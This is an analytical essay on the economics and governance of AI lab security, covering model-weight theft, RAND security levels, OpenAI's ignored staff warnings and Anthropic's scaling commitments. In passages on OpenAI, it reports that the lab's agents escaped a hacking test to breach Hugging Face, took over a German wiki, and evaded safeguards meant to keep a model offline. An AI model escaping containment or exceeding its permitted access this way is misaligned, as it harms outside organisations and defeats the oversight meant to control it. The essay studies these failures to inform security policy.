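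The need for computing power protects the lab's sales better than it protects the public, because a competitor needs enough chips to serve millions of people, while a criminal who wants help with one attack needs very few. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), so a million words would cost less than $7. Models that compute for a long time before answering cost more, but probably not enough to stop a well-funded criminal.

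*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could also erase years of a country's technological advantage in AI and intensify the race between countries. If DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap is right, "years" overstates what a thief would gain from today's models. The short gap would also limit the harm from misuse. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in four months, a theft gives criminals a four-month head start. They could still do serious damage in that time if software companies needed those months to fix flaws that the new model can find.

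A few months would matter much more if the stolen model could do AI research on its own. This is Leopold Aschenbrenner's greatest worry in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that China could use the stolen model to develop better ones, and that the American lead would vanish just as AI progress was speeding up. Both countries would then have to race without time for safety precautions.

Once someone copies a model, the lab can't recall the copy or stop it from working, whereas Uber could replace its stolen access key within hours. Citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Those models were much weaker than the ones labs train now, so the leaks are better evidence that copies spread than of how much harm they do.

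### Why a lab cannot wait for the first theft

In Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model, waiting for an attack can make sense because each loss is small and falls on the firm, which notices it and can add the missing defense before the next round. A theft of weights could break all of these conditions. One successful attack copies the entire model, the lab may not notice, and most of the damage may fall on others. The missing defense could be a secure building or a new kind of chip, which takes years to produce. If the lab did discover the theft, it could still protect its next model, so an early theft of a weak model might prompt better security while doing little harm. Aschenbrenner himself thought that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would do little for China. But a lab can't learn from a theft it doesn't detect, and the first one it detects may do serious harm.

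Labs can pay experts to test their security by attacking them. Ladish warns that hired testers cannot lawfully do everything a foreign state might do, such as threaten employees. Passing a commercial test therefore does not show that a lab could resist an intelligence agency. He thinks governments would have to help with the testing, since they employ the best attackers.

### How much protection is worth buying

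Gordon and Loeb's model can show how far apart the best budgets for a lab and for society might be. In the simple formula used earlier, the chance that a theft succeeds after the lab spends *z* is

*S = v / (az + 1)*

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that someone is certain to try to steal the weights and has a 25 percent chance of success if the lab spends nothing extra on security, so *v* = 0.25. With *a* = 0.01 per $1 million, the first $100 million of extra spending halves that chance. A theft would cost the lab $1.6 billion, or 40 percent of the $4 billion in profit from the earlier example. It would cost society as a whole, including the lab, $40 billion.

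The lab should spend until the last dollar saves it one dollar. In millions of dollars, that means

*0.25 × 0.01 × 1,600 / (0.01z + 1)² = 1*

so 0.01*z* + 1 = 2, and the lab spends $100 million. Replacing the private loss of 1,600 with the social loss of 40,000 gives 0.01*z* + 1 = 10, or $900 million.

| | Lab spends $100m | Lab spends $900m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Lab's expected loss | $0.20bn | $0.04bn |
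| Lab's expected loss plus spending | $0.30bn | $0.94bn |
| Expected social loss | $5.00bn | $1.00bn |
| Expected social loss plus spending | $5.10bn | $1.90bn |

The larger budget makes society $3.2 billion better off and the lab $640 million worse off. A lab that stopped at $100 million could truthfully tell its investors that it had spent the right amount on security, even though a one-in-eight chance of a $40 billion loss would remain.

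Nobody knows the real social loss, but a rough figure is enough to show that the lab would spend less on security than the loss to society justifies. A social loss of $4 billion would justify spending about $216 million, which is already more than twice what the lab would choose for itself, and a loss of $400 billion would justify about $3.1 billion.

The formula's assumption that money steadily lowers the risk is more doubtful. A state that badly wants a model may try harder when it meets an incomplete defense. Aschenbrenner reports one security expert's view that only something close to a government project could reduce China's chance of success to single digits. If so, a lab acting alone could not reduce the chance of theft by China to 2.5 percent for $900 million, and perhaps not at any price.

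These sums also leave out slower research, which Brundage considers a bigger drawback than spending on staff and equipment. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, researchers under strict security would wait for permission to run experiments, share ideas with fewer colleagues and sometimes be unable to export their results. Safety research could suffer more than other work, because much of it depends on wide access to the newest models.

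Even a slight slowdown in research could change the lab's decision. Suppose a year of research is worth $20 billion to the lab. The first $100 million of protection reduced its expected loss by $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. A slowdown of 0.5 percent, less than two days a year, would cancel that gain. If the other $800 million of protection slowed research by 10 percent, the lab would lose a further $2 billion. Society's gain would shrink from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion if society lost as much from the slowdown as the lab did. Society might lose less, since some of the lab's lost sales would go to competitors.

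Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. If only one lab accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security, it falls behind its competitors, but if every American lab accepts it, none loses ground to another. He argues that the country would do better to move at 90 percent of full speed and keep its lead than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. His comparison assumes that rivals would steal everything without the security measures and nothing with them. The slowdown is less worthwhile if security stops only some thefts, or if a theft gives away only part of the lead.

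### RAND's five security levels

Labs and governments need a way to describe how well a model is protected. The 2024 RAND study proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a set of measures meant to stop a certain class of attacker. The table combines RAND's attacker classes with the budgets and team sizes in the *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development.

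| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Small budget |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Modest effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | About 100 people, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, up to $1 billion |

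RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. It gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable states more than an 80 percent chance.

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some still much lower. Both were informed guesses, since labs do not publish enough for outsiders to check. Ladish thought commercial incentives might lead labs to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5. This matches the worked example, in which the lab has good reason to buy some protection but much less than society needs.

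In August 2026 RAND turned SL3 into a detailed standard, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 controls adapted from a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it addresses 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a lab could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

If that estimate is right, a lab that remains below SL3 is carrying security debt. Deferral only partly explains a failure to reach SL5, because some of the technology does not exist yet. A lab could still start on the parts that take longest.

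### The time and cost of SL5

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. The standard would put the systems used to develop models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in even more isolated areas, each inside a single building, where only approved code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any attempt to copy the weights, even if every other defense failed.

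Estimates of how long this would take depend on what the secure system has to do. Ladish cited a RAND estimate of up to five years for the necessary research and guessed, with little confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's budget. A third of a $9 billion annual budget would be $3 billion, more than three times the larger budget in the worked example. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government program and expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

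RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It concludes that builders could use proven technology today to construct SL5 data centers that only run finished models. These would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. A government could accept those limits for an emergency system, but researchers who change a model every day could not work under them.

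Experts also disagree about what SL5 requires. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, some of the experts RAND consulted believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A cost estimate is of little use until they agree on which measures would work.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The Task Force does not want labs to operate at SL5 immediately, so a lab would plan buildings and influence chip designs now but put off the rules that slow researchers until its models justify them. ailabwatch, a site that tracks lab safety, likewise argues that a lab cannot simply turn on SL5 when it needs it, and that trying to finish in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

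A lab that puts off the slow parts of SL5 loses the option to do them later, because it cannot add security features to a chip that a manufacturer has already designed. This differs from the real-options argument, in which a firm keeps its choices open by waiting. The early work is worth paying for if it preserves the lab's ability to act later, even if the lab never uses that ability.

Rebuilding late could also be expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. The study concerns delays from permits and power connections, not security. But if the cost is proportional to size, a lab that had to delay a 1,000-megawatt site by a year to rebuild it securely would lose more than $5 billion.

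### Aschenbrenner's alarm and Brundage's reply

Aschenbrenner, who had raised security concerns in an internal memo while at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that labs protected their work little better than ordinary startups. He predicted that they would leak crucial advances to China within 12 to 24 months unless this changed quickly. He believed that labs could fix the simplest weaknesses themselves but would need government help against a determined state, because only governments could vet employees thoroughly and had experience protecting military secrets.

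His deadline passed in mid-2026 without public evidence that settles the matter. He had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so DeepSeek's claimed gap of a few months might suggest that they had not. But DeepSeek may have done good research or used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Securing weights does not prevent this. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model, in July 2026, Transformer noted that nobody knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ingenuity.

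Algorithmic secrets, the techniques that let a lab train better models with the same chips, are even harder to protect than weights. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A lab can keep its weights in a few places, but a later RAND report notes that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Aschenbrenner believed that only dozens of people need the key details of each breakthrough, and he noted that trading firms keep secrets that are just as portable. Thiergart warned that restricting information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and he would focus on protecting the weights.

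Brundage is optimistic mainly because weights are large and few people need to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers can send questions to a model without being able to copy it. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the only connection out of its data center carries one megabyte a second, enough for more than 150,000 words. A thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the model. If the service needed ten times the capacity, copying would take just over two days, so limiting the connection helps only if someone also watches the traffic.

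He also argues that no lab has to bear the full cost alone. A lab that pays to develop a more secure chip also helps its competitors, so it has reason to spend less than the chip is worth to the industry. Governments and philanthropists could fund the research, and companies could share designs for systems that answer questions without exposing the weights. One of his priorities is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it.

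That technology still needs work. Thiergart and colleagues found that a leading Nvidia chip relied on a separate processor for some of its protection, and that manufacturers did not design such features to withstand physical attacks. Brundage says he has seen no argument that securing weights is impossible, but labs may still not manage it in time. Shared research also does little to reduce how much stricter rules slow work inside each lab, so a lab that adopted them would still fall behind unless its competitors did too.

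Aschenbrenner and Brundage agree that weights are worth protecting and that governments should help. They differ mainly over how much protecting weights achieves if algorithmic secrets leak. A rival with plenty of chips could use the leaked techniques to train its own model, so securing the weights would delay it only briefly. Brundage's case for protecting weights first is stronger if the rival is as short of chips as DeepSeek says it is, because training an equivalent model would then be much harder.

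### Whether better security encourages a race

Better security could inadvertently make countries race harder. If a rival can quickly steal the winning model, coming first is worth less and coming second is less dangerous. Suppose a country gains $10 billion for each month that it alone has the most advanced model. Winning the race is worth $10 billion if its rival steals the model after one month, but $120 billion if good security preserves the lead for a year. The larger prize gives both countries more reason to hurry. Patents encourage inventors in much the same way, by temporarily keeping imitators out.

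But a secure lead also gives the winner time to be careful. ailabwatch argues that if rivals could immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer could not put much effort into safety without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner similarly prefers a lead of one or two years to one of a month or two. Security may therefore make countries rush more before anyone has won but let the winner slow down afterwards. This helps only if the winner does slow down, which is not guaranteed.

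The objection about racing applies mainly to protection against rival states. Keeping a model from criminals does little to widen one country's lead over another, so the objection is a poor reason to delay SL3. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that even if the most capable states could still steal the model, they would not want terrorists to have it either, so stopping weaker thieves would still limit its spread.

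## OpenAI's staff warnings and late repairs

The best-documented claims that a frontier AI lab deferred security work concern OpenAI. The evidence is weaker than for Microsoft or Uber. A government board could question Microsoft's staff, and prosecutors could quote Uber's log, but most of the public record on OpenAI comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously.

Two investigations supply most of the detail. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, appeared in The New York Times on September 29, 2026, and drew on internal messages and interviews. Reuters published *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) five weeks later, relying mainly on five unnamed people familiar with the company. The Indian Express also carried the Reuters report. Some people may have spoken to both news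 organizations, so the two reports may not be independent where they agree.

### Early warnings

According to the five people who spoke to Reuters, some employees warned senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Its spokesperson did not say, in the reply Reuters quoted, what management had done about the early warnings.

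Competition could easily have had this effect. Anderson's argument for shipping first was about markets where an early lead can last for years. A frontier lab's lead lasts only months, so each week matters more. If a lab is three months ahead, a security project that delays its next model by two weeks uses up about 15 percent of the lead. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one former employee's opinion of the whole industry, and it doesn't show how OpenAI made any particular decision.

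### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of this in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which Malaysia's The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its two unnamed sources said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

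That reply is reassuring about the model weights but less so about everything else, because it means details worth stealing were in channels every employee could read.

Executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 and also informed the board, but not the public or the FBI. According to the two sources, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

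Silence was a much safer choice for OpenAI than it had been for Uber, whose $148 million settlement was largely a penalty for not reporting stolen personal data. Design notes contain no such data, so a company that hides their theft risks embarrassment but probably no comparable fine. In the terms used for Uber, the cost of discovery (*P*) was small, so hiding the theft could make financial sense even if discovery was likely.

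The executives' reasons also left out some of the people who might have gained from knowing about the theft. A private individual can sell what he copies, and other labs would have learned that somebody was looking for design notes in employees' conversations. Still, OpenAI's executives may have judged the danger of this theft correctly, since the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's. Even in mid-2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society.

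If so, the intrusion was the kind of early attack that does little damage and that a firm in Böhme and Moore's model learns from. OpenAI closed the route the hacker had used. But the five people told Reuters that the company continued to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, where intruders had found Uber's keys, and that this worried some employees. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters gave no date for the change.

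### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose warnings about Chinese espionage appeared above, argued in a 2023 internal memo that OpenAI could not protect its weights or its main algorithmic secrets from foreign states. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

He described what followed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and he received a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. The main charge was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, but he said the company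 told him it would not have fired him without the earlier warning over the memo.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic, and he has an interest in how people see his dismissal. Only OpenAI's personnel records could settle the disagreement.

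The dates don't fit together either. OpenAI told the New York Times, in a statement Jowitt repeated in *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, that it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident that alarmed him happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked there. Reuters reports that he took the memo to board members after the theft of the GPT-4 details. Either he meant a different incident that OpenAI has never described in public, or someone has the order wrong. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item once linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

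If Aschenbrenner's account is right, it describes a problem that none of the spending models includes, because they assume that the firm knows its own vulnerability. A board relies on managers for that knowledge, and those managers would have to slow their own projects if the board became alarmed. An employee who expects a formal warning for going to the board will probably stay quiet, and the board will then approve less security than it would if it knew the facts. Aschenbrenner told Patel that leaders called security their top priority but did not treat it as one when it required serious money or a trade-off.

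### Openness inside the company

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". According to the five people, anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Startups that let every engineer read every customer record have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Both accounts could be true, since the employees were describing most of the code and the company was describing the most valuable part.

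With a shared repository, a researcher can reuse a colleague's solution instead of writing a new one, and one correction can serve every project. Openness also helps with hiring. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. In 2024 Aschenbrenner said AI researchers' pay had risen fourfold or fivefold over the previous year. A lab that made its researchers ask permission to read each other's work might have to pay them even more, or lose them to a less restrictive lab.

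The same openness became riskier as AI improved. Reuters noted that the monorepo's density and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can now search that much material. This is close to what Geer and Wysopal meant by a rate shock, because OpenAI's expected loss could have risen even if every access rule had stayed the same.

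In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron, with the help of an Anthropic model, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. One of them told Frenkel and colleagues that he could have gained full access to OpenAI's Slack, where the 2023 hacker had copied material. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, at first wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and the company thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

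Broad access also helps a disloyal employee. On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom it accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters reported that, according to the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors have yet to prove these accusations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

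Several former employees told Reuters that the news did not surprise them. OpenAI said that its recent actions showed its security program "doing its job", and it did find the device. The company had also anticipated threats from insiders and was advertising for people to investigate them by early 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. But investigators usually start work after an insider has behaved suspiciously, while narrower access limits what the insider can learn before then.

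### Release dates

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often changed these tools to suit their work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created a vulnerability. A researcher who modifies a sandbox gets a result sooner and bears almost none of the risk. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly under Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, but it did not say when the reviews began.

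The strongest evidence of deliberate deferral concerns the same kind of testing. Some months before July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new protections followed. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages, so this account depends less on memory than the others. The executives' reason for waiting was also unrelated to whether the risk was real.

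OpenAI told them that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but that it recognized "a need to move faster" on security. The emails can't show how long better monitoring would have delayed the release. The executives chose badly if the delay would have been two days, but many of their competitors would have made the same choice to avoid a delay of two months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". One was an alert on June 27, after which the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

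Nolan (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site in an earlier incident that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. The public had not known about the incident until then, but unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A company that expects such an incident to stay private has little financial reason to interrupt a test over it, because the wiki's operators bear the damage and the company's customers never find out. This does not prove that OpenAI stayed silent for that reason.

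### The repair

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Reuters reported this figure from an unnamed source, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, now leads the effort to secure internal systems. This could help because he can move engineers without asking another department, but he is also responsible for releasing products.

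The size of the repair is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published how many production engineers it has or how long they worked on security. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes the effort more modestly, as developers setting aside some time. The total would be about eight person-years if a quarter of 400 engineers worked on it for one month, and 500 person-years if a quarter of 2,000 did so for a full year. Microsoft's halt in 2002 took roughly 1,400 person-years.

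Brockman said that the engineers used Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, to search the company's systems for weaknesses and help fix them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the program also uses AI tools to check new code and sort security alerts, and that OpenAI is investing in ordinary measures such as patching, isolated networks and access controls.

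In late August OpenAI was also still holding back part of its model development and had delayed Astra's release. In September, after new safeguards failed to keep its latest model off the internet, it paused training of its most advanced models. That pause came after the engineers had moved, so the August work had either not reached this weakness or not fixed it. On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release its next advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

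OpenAI then increased its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. It had started its bug bounty program in April 2023 (ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025)), the same month executives told staff about the intrusion. In March 2025, it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025)). In November 2026, the base maximum stayed at $100,000, but bonuses could bring the total to $172,000, and the midpoint of the usual reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026)).

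The ordinary rewards matter more than the maximum, because few researchers earn the maximum. Hacktron received $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, received $500 for a flaw that could have exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history to someone who had already compromised the user's device. OpenAI promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, but it had paid both before September 29, too early to qualify. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See told Frenkel and colleagues that his report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

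OpenAI also invited in testers from Cathedral Systems, a startup that had recently broken into Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's announcement, which Mediafax reproduced, also promised another internal "security sprint". The company published it after Reuters had asked for comment on the employees' warnings. OpenAI may have already planned these measures, but the timing suggests that the coming article affected at least the date of the announcement.

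### Whether earlier work would have been cheaper

When an interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI had not done this before, he said a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time, but the company would have had much weaker models to help and "would have made much less progress".

This is a serious argument for deferral, and it contradicts the usual assumption that repairs get more expensive with time. In the earlier example, a startup's $1 million repair would cost $1.5 million after a year, and repairing immediately was cheaper. If better AI tools halved that later cost to $0.75 million, waiting would cost about $0.65 million, including the risk of a breach, and the startup should wait.

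The argument, however, applies only to work that AI speeds up. A model can search millions of lines of code for flaws, but it does much less to help managers decide which researchers may see which projects, or to persuade those researchers to accept the decision. Several of the weaknesses that employees described were of this second kind, and OpenAI could have started fixing them in 2022. Better models also help attackers, as Hacktron showed. Brockman himself acknowledged that defenders had lost time.

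He added that early in 2026 some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a new sandbox designed to be as secure as possible on cloud infrastructure, so the company had not simply waited for better models. He did not say whether OpenAI used that sandbox for the tests that went wrong in July.

By a rough calculation, waiting could save little on labor compared with the cost of a pause. Suppose the repair would have taken 200 months of engineers' time in January but took only 100 in August because models had improved. At $40,000 a month, waiting saved $4 million. If a year of research is worth $20 billion to the lab, as in the earlier example, a week is worth about $385 million, and a one-week pause that stopped only a tenth of the research would cost about $38 million. Waiting was therefore cheaper only if early work would have lowered the chance of such a pause by less than about 10 percentage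 points. If the pause stopped all research, the threshold would be about one percentage point.

All of these inputs are invented, and the real comparison is less clear. Early security work might itself have slowed research, and it would not necessarily have prevented the pauses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told Frenkel and colleagues that the incidents came from careless model training as well as poor security. Tighter access controls would not have fixed the training. OpenAI also gained something by releasing its earlier models on time, and an outsider who doesn't know how much can't say whether deferring security work benefited the company overall.

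The harms and benefits are easier to weigh for everyone else. Hugging Face and the other organizations that OpenAI's agents attacked got none of the benefit of faster releases, but had to investigate and repair their systems because of a decision they had no part in. Several governments have since opened inquiries.

### A negligent lab or a well-chosen target

The harshest interpretation is that OpenAI knew its security was poor and chose speed anyway. The written exchange about release dates and the company's admission that it missed early signals both support this. The warnings are also harder to dismiss as one person's grievance because they came over several years and covered different subjects, from the code repository to the monitoring of tests.

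However, journalists who look for ignored warnings will tend to find them. If employees send forty warnings a year and one comes true, that is the one newspapers report, and employees who thought security was adequate have little reason to call a reporter. Five people are also a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff. Neither investigation could report how many warnings OpenAI acted on.

OpenAI describes itself as a heavily targeted company that has protected its most important assets. Attackers will find some weaknesses at any company that enough of them target, but no theft of OpenAI's model weights is publicly known. The company hired investigators, raised its bug bounties and appointed Stuckey well before the incidents of 2026, and by March 2025 it had funded 28 outside research projects on security.

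A lab may not notice a theft, so the absence of a known one is weaker evidence than it seems. Confidential documents are also worth stealing, not only model weights. According to Reuters, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI to benefit China. OpenAI's employees said too many people at their own company could read documents of this kind.

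The two accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI seems to have guarded its weights more closely than the rest of its systems and to have put off much of the other security work, at least once because a release date was near. A company concerned mainly with its own losses would have roughly those priorities. OpenAI could clear up much of the remaining doubt by publishing when it restricted its code and research documents and what its executives did after each warning.

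## Anthropic's security promises and share offering

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, tried to settle in advance whether it could defer security work. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to reach a given level of security before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. A lab that keeps such a promise can't leave the security work until after the release, even if the release seems urgent.

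### How a promise can prevent deferral

A lab may sincerely intend to secure its next model and still change its mind when the model is ready. By then its competitors may have released theirs, and security work that could have run alongside training would delay the release. A promise works only if the lab would lose something by breaking it, such as the trust of customers and staff.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab expects to finish a model in a year. Doing the security work during that year would cost $300 million, mostly in slower research, and would remove a 10 percent chance of a theft that would cost the lab $1.6 billion. The expected loss from theft is $160 million, so a lab that considers only its own costs skips the work. If it has promised to do the work and breaking that promise would cost another $200 million, skipping costs $360 million, and the lab does better to start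 on time. Any penalty above $140 million has this effect.

But suppose the year ends and the lab has not done the work, perhaps because the model improved faster than anyone expected. Keeping the promise now costs $1.5 billion, of which $1.2 billion comes from a six-month delay and $300 million from the work. Breaking it costs $160 million plus the penalty. The lab will keep its promise only if the penalty exceeds $1.34 billion, almost ten times the penalty that would have persuaded it to start on time. A lab is therefore most likely to break this kind of promise when it has fallen behind on the work.

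### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic tied its security promises to what its models can do. NBC DFW reported that Anthropic announced in March 2025 that it would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much.

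A firm that delays security investment until it learns more about a threat may keep finding reasons to delay, but Anthropic decided in advance which discovery would require it to act. This commitment is weaker because Anthropic runs many of the tests that show whether a model has met that condition, and a positive result may delay its product.

Some of Anthropic's promises were easier to keep. In October 2024, it said it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices, create an executive risk council and build an in-house security team. It later confirmed that it had set up the council and the team. None of these measures slows researchers much. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device suggests that the office searches were a sensible precaution.

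The harder promise was the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"). It was supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". As ailabwatch describes it, the standard left out three kinds of attacker:

- government programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider or inventing a new method of attack;
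- about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state;
- insiders who can request access to systems that process model weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop insiders as well as criminal groups. Anthropic left protection against states to a later standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. Without a plan, ailabwatch considered that promise no better than "trust us". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027, and ailabwatch saw no sign that the company could resist states by then. ailabwatch was judging from outside the company and acknowledged that Anthropic's security planning is opaque.

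### The insider exception

Anthropic added the exception for insiders in 2025, shortly before it had to meet the standard. ailabwatch presumes that it did so because it could not meet the earlier version. A lab that finds itself behind at the deadline would be tempted to do this, since changing a sentence is much easier than delaying a model. But the timing is the only evidence for this motive. Anthropic may also have concluded that no lab could keep the earlier promise, because some employees have to work with the weights.

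ailabwatch's other objection does not depend on Anthropic's motives. The exception probably covers many employees, and an outsider who takes over an employee's account can do much of what the employee could. Suppose 200 people can request access, and a criminal group has a 0.5 percent chance each year of taking over any one person's account. If those chances are independent, the group has a 63 percent chance of taking over at least one. It would still have to get past whatever other controls protect the weights. Even so, a lab that leaves insiders out of its standard may also be weaker against the outsiders it promised to stop.

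### Version 3.0 and the argument about rivals

Anthropic's policy already said that the company might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

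The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also had escape clauses. The table compares the three companies' policies as ailabwatch described them before Anthropic revised its policy in 2026.

| Lab | Security standards | What it may do if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 against most attackers; ASL-4, still unspecified, against states | Lower its safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
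| OpenAI | A "High" standard; a "Critical" one still undefined | Adjust its safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, and say so publicly, but stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4 | Make its adoption depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

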